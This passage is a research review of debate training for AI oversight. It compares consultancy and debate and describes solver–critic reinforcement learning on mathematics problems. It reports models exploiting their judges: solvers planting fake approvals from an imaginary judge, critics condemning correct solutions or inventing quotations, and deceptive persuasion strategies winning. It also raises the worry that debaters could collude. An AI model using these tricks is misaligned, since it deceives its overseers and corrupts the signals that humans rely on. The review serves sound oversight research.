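Debate differs from ordinary consultancy in several ways, so Arnesen and colleagues added two intermediate forms to separate the effects of these differences. In ensembled consultancy, the judge separately assesses one consultant for each answer, and the experimenters average the two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. Both forms use the models trained for single consultancy.

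The table gives accuracy averaged over the stages of training. "Easier" questions are the 66% on which the debater, before DPO, would have chosen to defend the right answer.

| Format | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

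Ensembling corrects a judge that is generally too trusting or too sceptical. Suppose the judge is 90% confident in the consultant with the right answer and 60% confident in the one with the wrong answer. In single consultancy it accepts both answers and is right half of the time. The second verdict leaves 40% for the right answer, so averaging the two gives the right answer (90% + 40%)/2, or 65%, and the combined verdict is correct. Ensembling added 4 points in the experiment, and letting the judge compare the two cases side by side added another 3. So seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate came from changes that require no interaction between the two sides.

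The last two points could come from the chance to answer an opponent or from having trained against one. The single-round experiments help separate these explanations. With only one round, neither side can reply, so debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge and only the training differs. The two sets of models started out level. In the second half of training, every debate model led to more accurate verdicts than every consultancy model, and the difference was significant for all but the last consultancy model. Judges were no more accurate after two rounds of debate than after one. This suggests that the benefit came from training against an opponent rather than from the chance to reply.

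The opponent may be most useful where the model is mistaken. Debate beat double consultancy by 3.7 points on the harder questions and by 0.3 on the easier ones, but there were fewer than 150 harder questions, so this difference could be chance. Accuracy rose with the debaters' skill in both groups (p < 10⁻⁴ for each), so the overall trend does not depend on the easier questions.

The 66% figure also shows that this experiment tested oversight across a pure information gap, in which the judge lacked only the story. Before DPO, the debater had read the story and still picked the right answer less often than the judge did after a debate. The comparison is a little unfair to the debater, which had not been trained to answer questions, but the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, is a much more capable model than the debater, an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

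### Better evidence, little refutation

The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the one that had only imitated speeches. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this drop was barely significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The presence of an opponent may explain the difference. An unsupported assertion looks weak next to a verified quotation, but in consultancy the judge has no opposing speech to compare it with.

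The debaters did sometimes appear to refute each other. In one debate about why a family is travelling through space, one side argued that they were missionaries who wanted to colonize planets, and the other argued that they hoped to make money. Each began its second speech by saying that the other's argument was "based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words. A debater can make that charge whichever answer is true, so it does little to help the judge decide between them.

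This experiment doesn't settle whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one, because the debaters may have been too weak to refute anything properly, or the judge may have ignored good refutations. Elasky and colleagues also saw no benefit from rebuttals, but left open whether training would change that. In this experiment, the debaters had trained to win two-round debates, and the second round still didn't help.

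It seems more likely that both sides learned to find better evidence, and that there was more of it for the right answer. Anthropic's earlier training runs fit this explanation. Debaters could quote as much as they liked, but the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training, and better debaters did not make a given judge more accurate. In the later study, the amount quoted nearly doubled and accuracy rose. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question, but the pattern suggests that the effect of quoting more evidence is worth testing.

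If better evidence is the cause, the gains should stop once debaters reliably find the best passages. Bowman points to a related limit of these tests. In a long enough debate, the debaters will have quoted the whole story, and the judge can read it and ignore the arguments.

### How much of the gain also helps a liar

The 82.5% win rate and 4-point rise in judge accuracy from Arnesen and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much training helped each side. The win rate corresponds to a gain of about 270 Elo points. If judge accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, which would fit the average of 77%, the honest side's lead grew from about 191 points to 230. The honest side therefore gained perhaps 290 points and the dishonest side 250, so most of what the debaters learned helped them equally well with either answer.

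As in the earlier 110/100 case, the judge does better when both sides train equally. But 250 points is more than the honest side's original lead, so a trained dishonest debater might beat an honest one trained only to imitate speeches.

The estimate probably exaggerates the gain. In the tournament, two debaters argued each question twice with sides swapped, and the one with the higher average confidence won the match. Averaging removes some of the luck, so the better debater wins a larger share of matches than of single debates. A safer guess is that the trained liar and the untrained honest debater would win about equally often. The tournament already includes debates between the two, so counting their results separately by which side was right would measure this directly.

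Either way, this is less reassuring than the result from Anthropic's runs, where the estimated 100 points fell well short of the honest side's lead. Here, a short training run on 1,252 questions was enough to overcome the honest side's lead. Self-play avoids this danger by training both sides together, as long as the model keeps improving at both.

### Whether other judges agree

A debater that trains against one judge may learn only that judge's weaknesses. To check for this, Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, with no special training, judge the same models. The debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The debaters' methods therefore carried over almost completely to the new judge, while much of what the consultants learned worked only on the judge they had trained against.

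The high correlation between the two judges is good evidence against tricks that work on a single model, like the "at first glance" opening, but weaker evidence against tricks that work on language models in general. OpenAI built both judges, and a bias they share would also produce a high correlation. The correlation also only measures agreement about who wins, so a second judge could agree on which debaters are persuasive while being wrong more often. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, debates between copies of the same model helped people but not most of the AI judges. Nobody has yet reported whether people judge more accurately after debates between trained debaters than after debates between untrained ones.

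### How far the training went, and what came later

Both studies used little optimization. Anthropic's runs lasted 50 steps. Arnesen and colleagues ran two iterations of DPO, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches, and trained only a small set of weights added to the model. The first iteration used speeches from a model trained only by imitation, so the debaters practised against a DPO-trained opponent only in the second. A strategy that takes many rounds of trial and error to develop would not have had time to appear. The researchers say that stronger models might find ways to confuse the judge, such as obfuscated arguments. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a co-author says that a competitive result would probably take the kind of investment that developers now put into training on human feedback.

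*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) ran a longer competition but changed the debaters' instructions, not the models' weights. It started with 35 instructions in seven families, including rational argument, flattery and deception. One deceptive instruction was simply "You lie". In each of 20 generations, the instructions competed in debates about hidden stories, the less successful half was removed, and a language model wrote variations on the rest.

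Instructions with higher Elo ratings also made the judge more accurate, with a correlation of 0.89. But the run had only ten questions, and one of the seven families consisted of deliberately bad instructions, which makes a strong correlation easier to get. In an example run with 100 questions, rational argument led for most of the competition, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. This reversal could be noise, but an experimenter who had stopped slightly earlier would have concluded that selection for winning favours reasoned argument.

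The same study also selected instructions by how well they helped the judge reach the right answer, which requires an answer key. Selecting for persuasion often worked as well or better on new questions, and performance usually dropped less from the training questions to the new ones. Many of these tests used only three to ten training questions, which makes it easy to overfit to the answer key. With 100 questions and the 32-billion-parameter model, performance dropped slightly less when instructions were selected for leading the judge to the right answer.

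In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) did train the models' weights, using prover–estimator debate. One model breaks the claim that a given answer is correct into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The models fell into uninformative or exploitative strategies instead of learning to reason truthfully. They had only 1 billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability, so the failure is weak evidence about the protocol.

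When Kenton and colleagues reviewed earlier work in August 2026, they gave only two examples of training debaters on assigned answers, the Anthropic update and the study by Arnesen's team. Kenton's team lets the solver choose its answer in training.

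## Reinforcement learning in which the solver chooses its own answer

A solver that chooses its own answer can give the right one, so it never has to argue for a falsehood, as a debater with an assigned answer does half of the time. The critic, however, gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects the solution, even if the solution is right. If the solver gets 70 of 100 problems right, the critic is the dishonest side in 70 of the debates, and that number grows as the solver improves.

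The main measure of success is now solver accuracy. In 2026, two teams trained models this way on mathematics problems with known answers that the judge never saw. In both studies, when the judge was weaker than the solver, solvers became more accurate with a critic than without one. Both teams also found that the critic learned to exploit the judge.

### When being right pays

Suppose the judge accepts a share c of right solutions and a share i of wrong ones, and the solver is right on a share p of the problems. The solver's average reward is

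pc + (1 − p)i.

If p rises by 10 percentage points and nothing else changes, the reward rises by (c − i)/10, so the gap between c and i is the solver's incentive to be right. The solver can also earn more by making its wrong solutions more convincing, which raises i and weakens that incentive. The critic earns more by lowering c or i. When most solutions are right, it gains more from lowering c, by getting the judge to reject right solutions.

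The table shows three invented cases in which the solver is right 70% of the time. The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient between the verdicts and the truth. It equals (c − i)√(p(1 − p)/(q(1 − q))), where q is the share of all solutions that the judge accepts.

| | Right solutions accepted (c) | Wrong solutions accepted (i) | Solver's average reward | Reward for 10 points more accuracy | Matthews coefficient |
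|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver exploits the judge | 98% | 90% | 0.96 | 0.008 | 0.18 |
| Neither side does | 75% | 30% | 0.62 | 0.045 | 0.42 |
| Critic exploits the judge | 5% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.07 |

In the first case the judge accepts almost every answer, and in the third it rejects almost every answer, so being right adds little to the solver's reward in either. A critic is useful in training if it keeps the judge from accepting almost everything without making it reject almost everything.

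### A critic that condemned everything

The smaller of the two studies used Qwen3-30B, an open model, as both solver and critic. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The judge was a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, in one set of runs and a copy of Qwen3-30B in another. In two-turn debates, the critic responded to the solution and the judge then decided. Four-turn debates added a rebuttal from the solver and a closing speech from the critic. For comparison, the researchers trained one solver with the judge but no critic, a setup they call consultancy, and another with the true answers.

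Solver accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, both forms of debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy but lower accuracy than training on the true answers. With the stronger judge, the accuracies of the four runs were hard to tell apart. That judge could distinguish right from wrong solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

But the weak judge became much less accurate after the first 50 steps of training on four-turn debates, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge declined in the same way, but more slowly. The transcripts show that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, for instance by calling it incomplete or not good enough to count as a proof. In four-turn debates, it also learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct and then attack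 it in the closing speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

The solver kept improving even though the judge would probably reject its work. This is possible as long as the judge is more likely to accept a correct solution (probability c) than an incorrect one (probability i). But if the critic keeps getting better at convincing the judge to reject correct solutions, c will fall towards zero and the gap between c and i will have to shrink too, so the solver may stop improving.

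The researchers blame the rules of the game, under which the critic gains nothing from being honest and always speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic when the solver can show that a criticism is baseless, or having both sides make closing statements at the same time. It is unclear whether such changes would solve the problem or the critic would find another trick.

The evidence for an advantage over consultancy is only suggestive. The published curves come from one random seed, and the researchers had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. The debaters' instructions also included a note about seeking the truth, and the researchers had not tested how much it contributed. A run of 100 steps, with 512 debates per step, cost about $250, so repeating the experiment would be fairly cheap.

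### The Google DeepMind runs

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a larger study in August 2026. They used a debater of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash and a fixed judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students. They trained the debater on half of the problems and tested it on the other half.

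One model plays both the solver and the critic. The judge's eight verdicts determine the reward, which is r for the solver and 1 − r for the critic. Private reasoning has no length limit in either role, and neither does the solver's solution, but the visible critique is limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

To train one turn of a debate, the researchers sample the earlier turns once and then sample several versions of that turn. They continue the debate from each version to its verdict and reward the version accordingly. The solver therefore learns which solutions survive criticism, and the critic learns which criticisms succeed against a given solution.

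The comparison runs used either the judge without a critic or a program that checked the final answer. The table gives the highest accuracy on the test problems.

| Training | Peak solver accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic (three runs) | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with a critic (four runs) | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers (one run) | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Before rounding, training on the true answers beat training without a critic by 4.67 percentage points. Adding the critic gained 2.11 of those points, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

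The 45% figure is uncertain because it divides one small difference by another and the top score comes from a single run. If that run's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, the same gain would close about 65% of the gap. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. Comparing peaks may also favour debate slightly, since a run that stays near its best accuracy for longer has more chances of a lucky measurement.

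The bigger difference came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's Matthews coefficient fell steadily. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. A developer with no answer key could not tell when to stop a run that lacked a critic, because the solver would still appear to be improving based on its reward.

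### What the solvers and critics learned

The solver without a critic learned to add fake comments to its solutions in which the judge, or an opponent who did not exist, declared the reasoning sound. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge checked less and less, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

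In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile one at a time, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, we know only that letter 8 has been typed. The solver had to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. It noted that any of the first seven letters might remain, which gives 2^7 = 128 combinations, and stopped there. It then had an imaginary opponent confirm the count and an imaginary judge approve the logic. The real judge accepted the answer.

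The right answer is 704. If k of the first seven letters remain to be typed after lunch, letter 9 could go in any of k + 1 positions among them, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch, so each choice of those k letters allows k + 2 orders. The solver had counted only the case in which letter 9 comes first after lunch, so an opponent could have disproved its answer with a single example.

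The critic provided objections of this kind in some debates. In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest possible product of two sums of ratios, given that the two sums add up to 8. Its answer, about 15.86, relied on one of the sums being about 3.62. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that no positive numbers produce that sum. The judge never found the true minimum, which is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, but it confirmed the objection and rejected the solution. Checking the objection was much easier than solving the problem, as debate requires.

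In another debate, the solution was right, but the critic accused the solver of contradicting itself over the rule for geometric sequences. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the accusation. Such bluffs became common as training went on. The critic often conceded early in training that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. It attacked real gaps in the reasoning, but also trivial ambiguities in the problem's wording. These attacks occasionally won some of the eight verdicts but rarely a majority.

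Under these rules, true objections had an advantage over false ones. The judge could read a short objection and work through the mathematics on its own. The solver, trained against the critic, no longer impersonated the judge.

The tricks also carry over from one problem to another. When the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size, training on the true answers led to much more overfitting, while gains in the judge's reward carried over better to new problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question. Best-of-N, the lower-compute substitute for training that Arcadia Alignment used, cannot show tricks carrying over in this way.

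### Whether the critic or the slower training helped

Debate training was also slower. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step) to a quarter of its usual value to keep two-player training stable. Only half of each batch trained the solver's first answer. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so none of them tested the lower learning rate.

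The lower learning rate matters because exploitation grows with training. Very roughly, a full run at a quarter of the learning rate changes the model as much as the first quarter of a normal run. The solver without a critic reached 90% impersonation about 30% of the way through training. Debate could therefore have been stable partly because the run ended before the solver had changed enough to exploit the judge.

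Some evidence counts against this explanation. Debate reached a higher peak, which slower training alone would not necessarily produce. The researchers also had solvers and critics from different stages of training play each other. The critic seemed to stop improving after roughly the first 25% of training and the solver after about 40%, but accuracy did not fall during the remaining 60%. They found no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which debaters forget how to expose lies and have to relearn it. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would show how much of the stability comes from the critic.

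### A weaker judge and one more turn

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer solve most problems itself, so it had to rely more on what the debaters wrote. Without a critic, the solver exploited this judge faster. Adding a critic made the judge's verdicts more reliable and the solver more accurate, and adding a rebuttal from the solver improved both further. With the rebuttal, the solver was almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a critic but no rebuttal.

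Without the rebuttal, the critic mostly made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters. The weakened judge was easily swayed. A rebuttal can expose an invented quotation because the judge can easily check the original solution. But the solver also used capital letters and made accusations of its own.

Preliminary tests with the normal judge showed no benefit from the rebuttal, matching what Elasky and colleagues found without training. The results with the weakened judge show that rebuttals can help in training, at least when the judge is too weak to expose a bluff itself.

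The order of speakers may matter as much as the number of turns. In the Qwen study, adding two turns gave the critic a closing speech that the solver could not answer, and the critic used it for surprise attacks. In the DeepMind runs with a rebuttal, the solver spoke last. More debate therefore does not favour the honest side in general. When most solutions are right, letting the solver speak last usually means that the honest side speaks last.

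### Players told to mislead

To test whether training would correct a solver that starts out trying to mislead, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to hide a subtle mistake in its work and give a wrong final answer. Accuracy started very low, and early in training the solver occasionally revealed its instructions in its solution. Over training it learned to ignore the instructions, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as without them.

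The solver also abandoned its instructions when it had no critic, so the judge alone, without debate, was enough to make right answers more rewarding than deliberately wrong ones. As before, accuracy held up better after its peak when there was a critic. With the weakened judge, the solver without a critic abandoned its instructions about 20% of the way through training and then began to exploit the judge.

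In another test with the weakened judge, the researchers told both players to mislead. The critic had to attack right solutions and defend wrong ones, so at first both players were trying to get wrong answers accepted. The rewards discouraged this, because the critic earned nothing when the judge unanimously accepted the solver's answer. Solver accuracy eventually peaked at about the usual level, but the verdicts were less reliable than with ordinary instructions. Training did not stop the critic from inventing arithmetic errors, because the judge kept accepting these false claims.

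The researchers describe this as a fairly mild test because an instruction in a prompt is easy to override, whereas a model that had acquired a deceptive goal in earlier training might resist correction. In the accompanying blog post, Kenton and colleagues add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win, since two models that preferred to help each other could fool the judge together. The researchers therefore want to start debate training before models are misaligned enough to collude.

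### Convincing the judge of the truth

Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues bears more directly on what a debater loses by arguing honestly. They kept the solver fixed and trained the critic with the true answers, using two rewards. One rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong. The other rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, which meant supporting right solutions as well as attacking wrong ones.

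The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict. They did not study the transcripts in detail, so they cannot say which.

An honest critic also has less room to gain, because it can improve its reward only on problems the judge would otherwise get wrong, while an ordinary critic is rewarded for every rejection. Kenton and colleagues believe that convincing the judge of the truth is considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. The two rewards and the two opponents differ too much for an exact comparison, but the result is worrying for anyone who expects honest persuasion to be easy to train.

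The debate rules may contribute to the difficulty. The judge decides only on the final answer, which can be right even if the reasoning is flawed. When the critic exposes a bad step, the judge may still have to work out the correct answer. Debating whether the reasoning is valid would avoid this problem, but researchers would then need reasoning already labeled as valid or invalid to check the results.

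### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies seem to contradict each other, since the judge's verdicts got worse with a trained critic in one but did not in the other. Kenton and colleagues attribute this mainly to how hard the problems were. They argue that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge the solutions, so the other study's researchers had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' own model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

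The limit on reasoning length may have encouraged the empty attacks. The Qwen study capped each piece of writing, including the private reasoning, at 768 tokens, or roughly 500 words. That is often too short to check a competition solution and find an error, but a critic that cannot find a real error can still win with strong language. The DeepMind critic, by contrast, could think for as long as it needed but could show the judge only a short result.

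The judges also differed. Llama 3.1 8B is much weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve two thirds of its problems and often reworked the mathematics before deciding. When Kenton and colleagues removed Gemini's reasoning, their critic also started bluffing. But the judge's strength probably isn't the whole explanation, because the copy of Qwen3-30B that served as a judge also became more likely to reject correct solutions.

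The DeepMind team saw much the same failure before it limited the length of critiques. In early experiments the critiques grew longer and longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Solver accuracy then collapsed, according to the blog post. In the Qwen study, the solver kept improving even though the unrestricted critic learned similar behavior. The Qwen runs may have been too short to show a collapse, or the weak judge may still have preferred correct solutions by enough to reward them.

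### An honest advantage or a product of the rules

Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models by default leads players to exploit the judge, unless the rules restrict them. So their result may show that honest argument has an advantage, or only that they restricted the dishonest side until it lost.

The word limit restricts the critic whether the solution is right or wrong. The solver was right about 70% of the time or more for much of the training, so the critic was usually the dishonest side and the limit mostly restricted dishonest arguments. If the solver were right on only 20% of the problems, the same limit would mostly restrict honest arguments. The judge's instructions also favoured the solver by warning that the critic is told to find flaws even in correct solutions.

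Limiting the critic does not by itself make solvers more accurate. If the limit had made the judge equally more willing to accept right and wrong solutions, the solver's incentive to be right would have stayed the same. The limit must therefore have hurt false objections more than true ones. The reason may be that a decisive error in a mathematics problem often takes only a sentence or two to state, while a baseless objection benefits from length and repetition.

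That advantage may not extend to other tasks. Kenton and colleagues worry that short critiques cannot explain subtle errors, which are the ones a judge most needs help with. An honest critic of a long research plan might need several pages. Barnes and Christiano describe obfuscated arguments, which would be even harder to critique because the critic has no short objection to make.

The exact word limit seems not to matter much within the range the researchers tried. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar peaks, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game. The researchers do not say how far the limit could rise above 150 before accuracy collapses. They discovered the problem on tasks with an answer key, which developers would not have where they most need debate. Developers would still notice a critic that wins almost every debate,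 because measuring win rates requires no answer key. A solver that exploits the judge would be harder to notice, because its rising reward looks like progress.

The limit applied only to visible text, so the results also suggest that the kind of compute matters. More private reasoning can help a critic find a real error, while more visible text gives it more chances to wear down the judge. If so, developers should let debaters reason at length in private but limit how much they write to the judge. This remains a guess, because Kenton and colleagues did not vary the amount of private reasoning.

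### Other ways to restrain the critic

A stricter alternative is to reward the critic only for flaws that someone can confirm. In *RLAC* (2025), a study of training on free-form writing tasks, the critic names a specific requirement that it expects the text to violate, and an external validator checks whether the text violates it. The result is used to train both the writer and the critic. As long as the validator is reliable, a forceful but baseless complaint gets no reward. This method resembles the quotation checker in Khan and colleagues' experiments and has a similar limit, because someone has to be able to check the claim without being persuaded by it.

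Training can fail even with an outside check. In Guan and Hou's prover–estimator experiment, a much stronger model judged the simplest claims and the estimator learned directly from those judgements, but the players still fell into poor strategies. Guan and Hou argue that the small size of their models does not fully explain this. They think ordinary training methods may not produce an honest strategy even when the rewards favour honesty in theory. Repeating the experiment with a larger model would test that claim.

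Kenton and colleagues tried two simpler changes, allowing draws and using a fixed critic instead of one that learns, but in preliminary tests neither did better than having no critic. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver. The Qwen researchers, however, mention unpublished work by Arcadia Alignment that suggests a fixed critic may do better than a trained one in a similar setting. This disagreement matters because a fixed critic cannot learn to exploit the judge and would reduce the compute needed for training.

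Kenton and colleagues also tried two methods without a critic. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster exploitation, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. Making the solver write in short numbered steps gave a lower peak and a faster decline. These failures make it less likely that extra structure of any kind would have done as well as a critic.

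### What the training costs

Debate training takes more steps to reach peak performance, and each debate requires a critique as well as a solution. If one model plays both roles, learning one can interfere with learning the other. Separate models would avoid this but would take twice as much memory. The software is also more complicated, and the game needs careful balancing. The finished solver takes no more compute to run, since developers discard the critic after training.

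The extra compute is worthwhile only if it helps more than it would if spent another way. Training longer without a critic lowered accuracy, so more steps alone are not a substitute for the critic. Kenton and colleagues do not report whether spending the same compute on a more capable judge would have helped more. A stronger judge might reduce exploitation by both players, but developers may not have one when they are training their most capable model.

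The DeepMind runs appear to be the newest published training of this kind. Both studies cover only competition mathematics, but Kenton and colleagues want to move on to tasks without clear answers, such as open-ended research. For those tasks, they propose training with smaller models and replacing the answer key with a more powerful judge that is not used in training.
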